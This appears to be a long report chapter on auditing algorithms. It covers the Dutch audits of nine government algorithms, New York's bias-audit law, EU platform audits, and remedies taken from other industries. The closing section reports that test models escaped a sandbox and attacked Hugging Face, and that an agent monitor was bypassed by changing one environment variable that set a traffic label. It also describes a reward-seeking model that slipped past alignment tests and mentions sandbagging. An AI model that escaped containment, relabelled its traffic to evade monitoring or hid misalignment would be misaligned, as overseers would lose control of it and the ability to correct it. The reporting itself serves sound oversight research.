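Suppose an agency that pays housing benefit has enough staff to check 12,000 claims a year by hand, and uses a model to flag claims that are likely to contain errors. The benefits department of the Dutch tax administration used such a model from April 2013 to July 2020, according to *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), a report by the country's public audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer).

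The auditors first ask what problem the model should solve and which law allows the agency to use it. They read the original proposal, the legal advice and the privacy assessment. A model can work well and still lack a legal basis. In 2019 the Dutch Social Insurance Bank tried out a scan that alerted municipalities to possible misuse of personal care budgets. The results were promising, but the health minister stopped the pilot because using the scan nationally would have required a change in the law, which nobody could have learned from the program itself.

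Next, the auditors ask where the training data came from and who decided which past claims to check. They need records of earlier enforcement campaigns as well as the data. The Court of Audit gives the example of an agency that once pursued cohabitation fraud, in which people falsely claim to live alone, harder than other offences. Suppose equal numbers of men and women claim, and 5% of each group's claims contain an error. If inspectors checked 2,000 women and 500 men, they would find about 100 errors among the women and 25 among the men. A model trained on these results that counts unchecked claims as correct would learn that women make four times as many errors.

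For the development stage, the auditors examine the team's choices, using the source code, the version history and notes on rejected models. A code audit would belong to this stage. In *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, Beckstrom, chief data scientist at the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, suggests comparing the chosen model with others. If a list of ten simple rules finds as many errors as a complex model, an agency that chose the complex model has made its decisions harder to explain and gained nothing. Auditors could not learn this from the finished program, because it does not contain the alternatives.

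Before launch, auditors check whether the model works on claims outside its training data. They look at the test results for each group of claimants and, if they can, run the tests again. Beckstrom warns that results will probably look too good if the developers tested the model on the data they trained it on. For example, 60% of the claims it flags in the training data might contain errors, but only 20% of the new claims it flags.

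After launch, the auditors learn how officials use the flags by watching them work and reading case files. Ugale (2026) observes in *Bias in the Loop* that fraud examiners tend to rely too much on an AI's risk score and to look for familiar patterns of fraud. An official who sees a flag might treat a missing document as a sign of fraud instead of asking for it. To test for this, auditors could give two groups of officials the same files, hide the flags from one group, and compare the decisions.

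Monitoring concerns whether the model still works, and the evidence is the outcome of the agency's checks over time. Suppose that in the first year the model flags 12,000 claims, mostly because the claimant's income has changed sharply, and 2,400 of them (20%) contain errors. Parliament then opens the benefit to self-employed people, whose income often changes sharply for ordinary reasons. The model flags another 24,000 claims, of which only 720 (3%) contain errors. The share of flagged claims with errors falls to

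$$\frac{2{,}400+720}{12{,}000+24{,}000}=\frac{3{,}120}{36{,}000}\approx 8.7\%.$$

The officials can still check only 12,000 claims. If they pick these at random from the flagged ones, they will find about 1,040 errors instead of 2,400, and two-thirds of the people they check will be self-employed. As with the bank's default model, the code has not changed, but if auditors approved it by reading it before the new law, their approval is now out of date.

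Updating the model can create a different fault. If the agency retrains it every year on the results of its own checks, the model learns only about the kinds of claim it already flags. *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024) recommends random sampling to reduce the risks of such systems. If officials also check 1,000 random claims and find 50 errors, but the model had flagged only five of them, the auditors can tell that it misses about nine errors in ten.

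When a model is retired, the auditors look for a shutdown plan, archived versions, and a list of other systems that received its output. The Dutch benefits department stopped using its model because the model did not comply with privacy law, and the data protection authority found the model's use of nationality discriminatory. Without the model, the department needed more people to check claims. If officials copied the model's old flags into another database, some claimants could face extra checks for years after the shutdown.

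### Checks between full audits

In continuous auditing, software runs selected checks all the time, and people carry out a full audit at intervals or after an important change. For the benefits model, the software could calculate each month the share of checked claims that contain errors. It could also compare the hash of the live model with the hash of the approved one. With a true error rate of 20% and 1,000 checks a month, the monthly result would usually be between about 17.5% and 22.5%. An alarm set to go off below 16% would rarely do so by chance, but it would go off soon after the self-employed claimants arrived.

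Someone has to decide in advance which changes are material enough to require a new audit. Correcting a spelling mistake on a screen should not require one, while retraining the model or adding a data source probably should. The EU AI Act's rule on substantial modifications works similarly. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a design by Knoblauch and Großmann (2023) that connects a developer's monitoring tools to audit software and a certification process. The design produces standardised reports that regulators can use to assess compliance.

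Automatic checks can find only what somebody has chosen to measure. For example, an alarm on the error rate would not show that officials had begun asking self-employed claimants for far more paperwork than other claimants. The auditee usually runs these checks, so outside auditors need the raw results and a copy of every alarm.

### Three published procedures

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021. The framework groups its questions under governance, data, performance and monitoring, and suggests evidence for auditors to collect on each. Under performance, auditors examine a system's parts separately and then the system as a whole.

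The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a guide specifically for machine learning. *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, published by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, explains that the offices drew on pilot audits and their experience with conventional software. The guide includes a catalogue of audit methods. Beckstrom thinks much of the work doesn't require highly specialised knowledge, since any auditor can ask whether the agency has a clear goal and who will maintain the model after the consultants leave. Reproducing a model does require someone who understands machine learning. The UK's National Audit Office reported in *How to audit artificial intelligence models* that it had come across few machine learning models used in decision-making, so it has had few chances to practise.

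ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its systems, audit itself and correct problems. An outside certification body checks that it does this. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check every year. The certifiers may look at a particular model's records as an example, but the certificate does not mean that the model is accurate or fair.

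An audit of organisational process checks whether the agency tested its model for bias, while an audit of the system measures the bias itself. Their results can differ, because an agency may follow a good procedure but test the wrong groups, or have no procedure and a fair model by luck. ISO/IEC 42001 certification examines process. The American framework and the five-country guide include both kinds of audit, as does SMACTR, which is for company staff, but auditors without the time or skills to run tests may examine only the process.

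### Nine Dutch algorithms

In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published its audit of nine algorithms used by the Dutch government. It applied criteria from its own *Understanding algorithms* (2021). These cover governance, the model and its data, privacy and IT controls, with ethical questions spread across all four. The main results cover 12 elements, from the division of responsibilities to backups. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on any of them.

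Three algorithms passed and six failed:

| User | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-testing agency | Assess medical fitness to drive | Passed |
| Fines collection agency | Match traffic fines to names and addresses | Passed |
| Benefits intelligence agency | Alert municipalities to welfare payments that may be wrong | Passed |
| Enterprise agency | Flag risky claims for COVID-19 business support | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
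| Benefits department | Assess claims for housing benefit | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess claims for state pensions | Failed, mainly on IT controls |
| Police | Forecast where and when crime is likely | Failed on several points, including bias checks and privacy |
| Justice ministry's migration directorate | Search for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | Failed on several points, including control of outsourced work |
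| Identity data agency | Check the quality of passport photos | Failed on several points, including control of outsourced work |

None of the six organisations that failed could tell whether only the right employees could access the data or change the algorithm. Reading the code would probably not have revealed this problem. The problem also undermines code audits, because if an unknown employee can change the program, nobody can be sure that the version the auditors read is still running.

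The auditors saw the models and could explain in outline how they worked, but their findings on bias mostly concern process. The auditors could not rule out bias, and they reported that most of the organisations did not check for it. A failed audit therefore does not show that an algorithm discriminated against anyone.

An audit of process found that the identity data agency had outsourced its passport-photo software under a contract without clear terms about the algorithm, and did not know which variables the software used. The agency therefore could not check whether the software rejected photos of some nationalities more often. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of answers to questions from parliament, the government explained that the software checks the size and position of the head and that an official makes the final decision. It added that the software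 relies partly on contrasts between pixels. Someone would have to test the software on a varied set of faces to learn whether it works equally well for light and dark skin.

Passing the audit did not mean that an algorithm's output was correct. When members of parliament asked how often the alerts about welfare payments were correct, the government replied that it had no figures. The evidence for the driver-testing algorithm was better. The government said that periodic samples of the algorithm's decisions had revealed no shortcomings and that a person reviewed every case that would lead to a driving ban.

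The pass rate is also weak evidence about the rest of government, because the Court of Audit had picked algorithms it thought likely to cause problems. In *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer betreffende overkoepelende / overige vragen* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023), the court declined to estimate how many other government algorithms would fail, since its sample was not representative and no complete list of them existed.

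### What happened after the Dutch audit

The state secretary for digitalisation asked ministry experts whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use while they were being fixed. The experts thought the risks were sufficiently under control. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying.

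The justice minister replied that the police were working on every point, that the auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and that most of the others existed but lacked adequate records. The police objected that the auditors had applied general privacy law, although a separate law governs police data. These are reasonable objections to the idea that the police had been careless, but a later auditor cannot tell whether anyone carried out a check that the police did not record.

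The ministry also asked how the migration directorate's simple search function could be biased. One possible answer is that searches fail more often for names that officials spell in several ways, which would make people from some countries harder to find. The state secretary for justice nonetheless accepted responsibility for the outsourced software and promised an impact analysis. The police have since discontinued their forecasting system, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024).

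Two years after the audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) surveyed the government's AI systems and counted 433. Organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of them and had entered only 5% of the systems in the public register of algorithms.

Auditors were still finding similar problems in 2026. In February, inspectors from the Dutch justice ministry criticised the probation service for using faulty algorithms to estimate offenders' risk of reoffending (DutchNews.nl, *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks*, 2026). In September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) described a report that the US tax agency had hundreds of uses for AI and had not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

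Local audit offices can also give early warnings. In 2021, Rotterdam's audit office warned that the city's welfare-fraud model might be using gender and residential area, according to the magazine Compact. Two years later, after obtaining the model, journalists measured how gender affected its scores.

### Inside AstraZeneca's audit

In 2021 the drug company AstraZeneca had an outside auditor check its use of AI against the company's own ethical principles. *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (Mökander, 2023) draws on 12 months of observing how the company prepared for and underwent this audit. Mökander and Luciano Floridi had already published the case study in 2022.

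Mökander and Floridi found that the main difficulties were familiar problems of running a large organisation. AstraZeneca had to apply the same standards in units used to making their own decisions, decide what the audit would cover, persuade staff to change how they worked, and measure whether anything had improved. Some training data and models came from external partners, and Davis and colleagues note that this limited what the company and its auditors could examine.

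Measuring improvement is probably the most serious of these difficulties. A company can count the employees who have completed ethics training much more easily than the harmful decisions the training prevented. The study covers a single company, and Mökander discloses that AstraZeneca funded his doctorate. The study is useful evidence about what makes such audits hard, but it cannot show how much they reduce harm. Mökander concludes that well-designed audits, despite significant limitations, help organisations find and reduce some ethical risks.

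### Faults between components

An auditor can follow a model through every stage and still miss a fault in its connection to another system. Suppose the housing benefit form asks for monthly income, while the tax office supplies annual income, and both files use the label "income". A claimant who correctly reports €2,000 a month has a tax record of €24,000. The model flags the claim because the figures differ by a factor of twelve, even though the form, the tax database and the model would each pass a separate test.

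Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that dealt with such connections. They distinguish connections between the components of one system, between a system and the people or institutions around it, and between two AI systems. In the last case, the benefits agency might use a commercial language model to summarise claimants' letters and feed the summaries into its own model. If the vendor updates the language model, the agency's flags may change even though its own code has not. Davis and colleagues found that audits rarely traced effects from one system to the other, because they assessed the supplier's model and the customer's system separately.

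Aviation has had dedicated audits of these connections since the 1960s, but they do not prevent every failure. Davis and colleagues cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people and involved an inadequately reviewed software update combined with gaps in pilots' training.

AI auditing has far fewer established methods and standards to build on. About two-thirds of the 58 documents Davis and colleagues reviewed proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard. Only 10% assessed whether connected parts were compatible, and 7% assessed whether anyone had clear authority over them. Nearly three-quarters used an internal approach, which Davis and colleagues link to restricted access. Their search ended in November 2024 and relied mostly on academic databases, so it may have missed newer audits and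 work inside companies.

### Objections to life-cycle audits

A life-cycle audit covers so much that it can leave little time for any one question. The Dutch auditors, for example, did not measure bias themselves. A broad audit can still show where to look more closely, as it did with the passport-photo software, but this helps only if someone follows up with a test.

Life-cycle auditors also depend heavily on documents that the auditee wrote. Verma and colleagues report that developers often see documenting the life cycle as optional and time-consuming, so the records may be incomplete even if nobody is hiding anything. An auditor can compensate by interviewing staff, watching them work and tracing a sample of claims from application to decision. Missing records are themselves a finding, though the police's objections show that an auditor should distinguish a missing safeguard from an undocumented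 one.

The workload is harder to avoid. If a full audit took 60 working days, auditing all 433 Dutch systems would take about 26,000 days, or well over 100 person-years. Audit offices can concentrate on the riskiest systems and use automatic checks for the rest. But the Dutch organisations classify most of their systems as minimal risk themselves, so an audit office that relies on these labels could overlook a harmful system that its owner has misclassified. Auditing a few randomly chosen "minimal risk" systems would help catch such mistakes.

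Critics of certification argue that a certificate describes how an organisation works more than how its systems behave. Supporters can answer that a test result may be out of date after the next update, whereas a company with good procedures will test the new version too. Both kinds of evidence are useful, so an agency buying a benefits model should ask the vendor for its certificate and recent error rates for each group of claimants.

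## Audit laws in operation, and what auditors report

The Dutch public bodies had no say in who audited their algorithms, whereas New York City and the European Union require companies to hire outside auditors themselves. Neither law centres on source code. New York's Local Law 144 requires calculations of how a hiring tool treats different groups, while the EU's Digital Services Act requires an opinion on whether a very large online platform has met its legal obligations.

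### What New York's law requires

Since July 2023, employers in New York City have needed a yearly "bias audit" of any automated tool that substantially assists their hiring or promotion decisions. The auditor must have no financial stake in the outcome. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. For scoring tools, these compare the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores how scores are distributed on either side of the median. They worked at Holistic AI, a firm that carries out these audits.

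Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which looks perfect. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% and 5%, and the ratio among those invited is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.15}\approx 0.33.$$

The employer would only have to publish the first figure.

The employer could keep using the tool even if the published figure were 0.33, because the law sets no pass mark, though the employer might still face a claim under other discrimination laws. The auditor does not have to examine age or disability. Cen and Alur note that the rules also do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect beyond the required figures, or whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

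The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so one company could have a tool audited while another uses the same tool without an audit. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, add that the definition excludes models whose weights people set by hand, even if they do so to discriminate. The law therefore leaves out many of the handwritten rules that an external code audit is best at finding.

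### Few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits as job applicants might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students spent up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired graduates of their university. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Only 11 employers had published both.

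The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. They may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs was out of scope. Some may have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it where the students did not look. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but cannot tell how many of the rest were required to. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another used automated tools elsewhere but avoided them for jobs in New York.

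An employer with a bad audit result has a reason not to publish it. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published ratio below 0.8 could serve as evidence in one. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

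The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that test. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the study began and did not answer when the researchers asked why. The researchers cannot prove that employers withheld bad results, but the pattern is what one would expect if they did.

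### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits in 44 published reports found by November 2024. In 53% of these audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study's figure, which counts individual ratios rather than audits, because one audit can contain many ratios. If an audit contains 30 ratios, and each has a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, at least one will be below 0.8 about half the time. The later sample may also contain worse results.

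In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.90. Another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected them all, the selection rate for women would be 90 in 300, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.60. If the tool selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with unknown data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

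Some auditors did not use data from real applicants. The rules allow "test data" when there is too little hiring data for a statistically meaningful audit, and 16% of the reports relied on it. In at least one of these, the auditor created the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on an applicant's group, so such an audit will tend to produce reassuring ratios no matter how the tool behaves.

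The rules also let auditors pool data from several employers. Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to share results from the same analyses. Because each employer may set its own threshold for who advances, pooled figures can hide an individual employer's results, just as pymetrics' overall ratio of 0.90 hid the positions that failed.

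### What independence achieves without access

Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The auditors' most common difficulty was getting data. The law puts duties on the employer, but the vendor usually holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited non-disclosure agreements. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get the data.

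The same auditor said that the city's guidance barely mentioned how to choose the sample, so someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules forbid guessing applicants' race or sex, but auditors reported that people still guessed them from names. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the national population is about half male and half female.

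The auditors also disagreed about what independence means. Some advised clients on how to reduce bias, while others thought an auditor should never give advice. A few early audits came from another department of the employer's company, on the theory that this was independent enough. Many auditors already had a relationship with the client. One argued that working closely with clients improved the audit because it improved their data.

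Independence can keep an auditor from altering the result, but it does not correct flawed data. If an honest outside auditor receives hand-picked data, the resulting ratio will be misleading even if the calculation is correct. An employee with the full hiring records could produce a more accurate ratio, but the employer might withhold it.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024), a companion report on the same interviews, credits the law with creating a standard test and prompting some companies to take more care over their use of AI. The institute still concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a robust system of outside audits that made hiring fairer. The interviews took place during the law's first seven months, when auditors and employers were still learning the rules, but the problems with data continued. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI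 hiring systems* (2025), by Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of another auditing firm, lists data requirements and data reliability among the issues that future laws should address.

### Enforcement in New York

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. Applicants who do not know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called that enforcement "ineffective".

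DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It also had trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

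These reviewers missed most of the potential problems even though they were checking published documents rather than software. A law that required auditors to submit findings about source code would need officials who could judge how carefully the auditors had read it.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, advised employers to prepare for stronger enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but events in 2026 make their prediction more plausible. Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner, and the city gave the department more money, more staff and a new research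 and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) identifies algorithmic decision-making as one of Levine's early priorities and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. In October, Levine said that the city's AI strategy would emphasise enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

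More staff should help the department catch bad calculations and missing reports. But unless the law or its rules change, employers will still decide whether the law covers their tools, and they can still legally publish a correctly calculated ratio of 0.33.

### The yearly audit of very large platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform to give its auditor access to all relevant data and to its premises, and to answer the auditor's questions. An auditor could therefore ask X for the 30 ranking weights missing from its public code in 2025. The platform still chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor must not have recently sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit.

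The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one minor duty gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 20. The separate conclusions are therefore more informative than the overall opinion. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the platform must either adopt them or explain why not.

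An auditor judges a platform's compliance against a benchmark, which the platform itself proposes under the detailed rules. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) point out in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* that an auditor with reservations about the benchmark can record them as comments on a positive conclusion. For example, suppose a platform aims to handle 90% of reports about illegal posts within a week, and the auditor finds that it handles 95% in that time. If the auditor thinks two days would be a more suitable limit, it can still give a positive conclusion and say so in a comment.

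The conclusions have to offer "reasonable assurance", which is a high level but short of certainty, because auditors check samples and can miss a well-hidden fault. Auditors can also reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. For a recommender system, they might interview the engineers, read the platform's own test results, or run new tests on the live system. The opinion doesn't show whether anyone tested the algorithm, so readers have to check the auditor's description of the work.

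Terzis and colleagues are most worried about the "Big Four" accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which audited the accounts of 497 of the S&P 500 companies in 2017. A sentence added shortly before the EU adopted the detailed rules states that the conflict-of-interest provisions should not exclude a platform's financial auditors. A firm could then lose a large accounting client by giving a negative opinion on its algorithms. The Big Four can also hire specialists to examine the algorithms, but a specialist who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient, and the lead auditor decides how much of the specialist's criticism goes into the final report.

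The platforms published their first audit reports in late November 2024, after that paper appeared. EY had audited Google and Meta, and KPMG had audited TikTok, so the prediction that large accounting firms would take much of the work was correct, although X hired FTI Consulting and Wikipedia's owner hired Holistic AI. It is harder to establish whether the accounting firms were more lenient, because each platform had one auditor and nobody repeated the work. A regulator could find out by having a second team re-examine a random sample of the conclusions, as the experimenters in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

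Britain's Online Safety Act gives the communications regulator, Ofcom, more influence over who does the work. When Ofcom wants an outside report on a platform, it either appoints the "skilled person" who writes it or approves the platform's choice. But Ofcom orders these reports case by case, while the EU audits take place every year.

### Audit-washing

Audit-washing is the use of an audit to give a company credibility without subjecting it to real scrutiny. It can happen even when the auditor is honest, because the company can claim more than the auditor checked. Gerchick and colleagues quote a hiring vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed its results on a dashboard where every light was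 green.

Raji and colleagues describe a case in which no auditor was needed. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised that its product was "100% accurate" across demographic groups, as measured by a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if true, this did not address the main complaint about the company, which was how it had collected people's photographs.

Code audits are open to the same abuse. A vendor could truthfully advertise that independent experts had read its source code and found no use of race or sex, even though the experts had never seen the weights and the trained model favoured men. Publishing the audit's scope next to its result makes customers harder to mislead, but only if they read the scope.

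### Surveys of the people who audit

Interviews about one law may reflect that law's peculiarities. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) studied the whole field. They identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved or was directly relevant to algorithm audits, received 152 responses to an anonymous survey, and interviewed ten industry leaders. They found no widely used standards for what an audit should include, so a company's claim to have passed one is hard to verify. They recommend compulsory independent audits against clearly defined standards, and disclosure of the main findings so that other experts can review them.

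Ojewale and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, interviewed 35 practitioners and examined 435 auditing tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards or measure a system's performance. The practitioners also needed help with the work before and after measurement, such as discovering harms and pressing for change, but the available tools were much less useful for that work. An auditor who can measure fairness may still be unable to get the data or to make anyone act on the result.

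These studies are good evidence about auditors' working conditions, since auditors know firsthand whether a vendor refused them data, but weaker evidence about which audits succeed. Auditors can't report the faults they missed, they stand to gain from laws that create more auditing work, and those who feel strongly about the subject may be more likely to answer a survey.

Such studies also cannot isolate the effect of reading source code. If auditors who had seen the code reported twice as many faults as those who had not, the code might be the reason, but companies that share code may also share more data, allow more time and hire better auditors. Comparing New York with the EU does not isolate the effect either, because the two laws differ in almost everything else as well as access. A fair test would use a set of hiring tools with known faults and give every auditor the same data and the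 same number of days, but give the code only to a randomly chosen half of the auditors. The sandbagging game came close to such a test, though it tested the effect of permission to retrain a model and had only one team of auditors.

### Remedies from other industries

Other industries have had the same problems with auditors for much longer. Raji and colleagues reviewed the research on what helped, and the evidence is strongest for changing who selects and pays the auditor. Studies of car inspections support the same conclusion as the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors. Drivers who can choose an inspector tend to choose a lenient one and are less likely to return to a test station that fails their car. Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that auditees pay into a central fund. New York City could charge employers a fee and assign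 their auditors.

A second remedy is to stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned large consulting fees from it. Later research found that financial auditors did poorer work for clients who seemed likely to buy other services from them, and that car test stations with more services to sell passed more cars that broke emissions limits. One study of expert reports on company takeovers found no such effect. Auditors in New York have an incentive to sell other services, since two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed said that broader advice on responsible AI was more lucrative than the audit.

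Making companies change auditors regularly has less support. A new auditor may notice problems the old one had come to overlook, and one study found that companies corrected their published accounts more often in the two years after a change of lead auditor. The study found few other benefits, though, and a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from the beginning, which could take up most of the first audit for a codebase of 600,000 lines.

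Training and clear standards help auditors reach consistent results. In one study, food safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. But if standards are very detailed, auditors may complete the checklist without thinking. Strict licensing has shown no clear effect on quality in accounting, dentistry or teaching, and it reduces the number of people who can do the work. Raji and colleagues therefore prefer accreditation by a professional body.

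Surprise visits prevent auditees from preparing for the audit. Patients at 205 English hospitals reported cleaner wards during inspection periods, which suggests that some hospitals cleaned up for the inspectors. A software company could similarly give auditors a tidier version than the one it runs, so an auditor might ask without notice for the hash of the live system.

A public register of audits would make it harder for companies to hide bad results. While collecting the New York audits, Gerchick and colleagues noticed that employers or auditors were overwriting each old report by posting the new one at the same web address. They want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would keep them all available. Research on publishing inspection results is mixed, though. One study found that restaurants and other food businesses complied better when the results were public, but others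 found no improvement, and some cities' restaurant grades rose gradually until they meant little. As a compromise, American regulators leave defects in an accounting firm's quality controls out of the public inspection report if the firm fixes them within 12 months.

Complaints can help regulators decide which organisations to inspect. Complaints about nursing homes, for example, predicted how the homes would perform at later inspections. But people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems to city helplines such as 311, and many job applicants cannot tell that a hiring tool has treated them unfairly. New York could add random checks of employers to its complaints system, including employers that say the law does not apply to them.

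Raji and colleagues warn that these remedies may depend on one another. Even if the city appoints and pays the auditor, the auditor will calculate a meaningless ratio if the vendor sends the wrong data, and an auditor with complete access may find the fault but not report it to a valuable client.

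## Outside assessors working inside AI companies

Most of the outside auditors described so far worked with whatever the auditee or a court gave them. In 2026, developers of the most capable AI models began to let outsiders work in their offices, on company computers, with some of the access employees have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this an embedded assessment. The assessors work for another organisation, as in an external audit, but they can test live systems and question the engineers, as internal auditors can. If they stay long enough, they can also follow a model from training to use, as in a life-cycle audit. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

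### Why the most capable models prompted it

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself.

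A review of source code doesn't show what is in the model's weights, which tasks employees hand over to the model, or what managers do when a monitor raises an alarm.

The first embedded assessment, in March 2026, shows what an outsider can find with more access. An employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one environment variable, a setting outside the program, changed the label and let the traffic bypass the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone reading the monitor's code might have noticed that it relied on a label, but to find the flaw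 they would also have needed to know how the labels were assigned.

A test of the monitor alone could have missed the flaw completely. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions in the traffic it sees, but a fifth of all traffic carries the wrong label. If harmful actions are equally common in both parts, the company catches

$$0.95\times0.80=0.76,$$

or 76% of them. It catches fewer if an agent that intends harm can choose its own label.

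The company's own tests can also miss severe misalignment. Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect it in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, although the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outside assessors who can test such a model themselves give the company a second opinion.

### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence, as the yearly audits of online platforms showed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, which tell readers how much an audit's conclusion can bear:

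- AAL-1, limited assurance, takes between a few weeks and a few months. The auditors query several versions of one system, can switch some of its safety filters off, and receive a small amount of internal information. They take the company's statements largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, but they can't detect deliberate concealment.
- AAL-2, moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditors get grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews with staff. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examine is the one in use. They still assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving them.
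- AAL-3, high assurance, lasts for years. The auditors have white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision. They rely on their monitoring tools working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. Someone other than the auditee pays them.
- AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to hold even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat, as an arms control treaty might require. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and hardware produces cryptographic evidence of what it has run. What remains to be trusted is mainly that well-studied cryptography is sound and that nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks.

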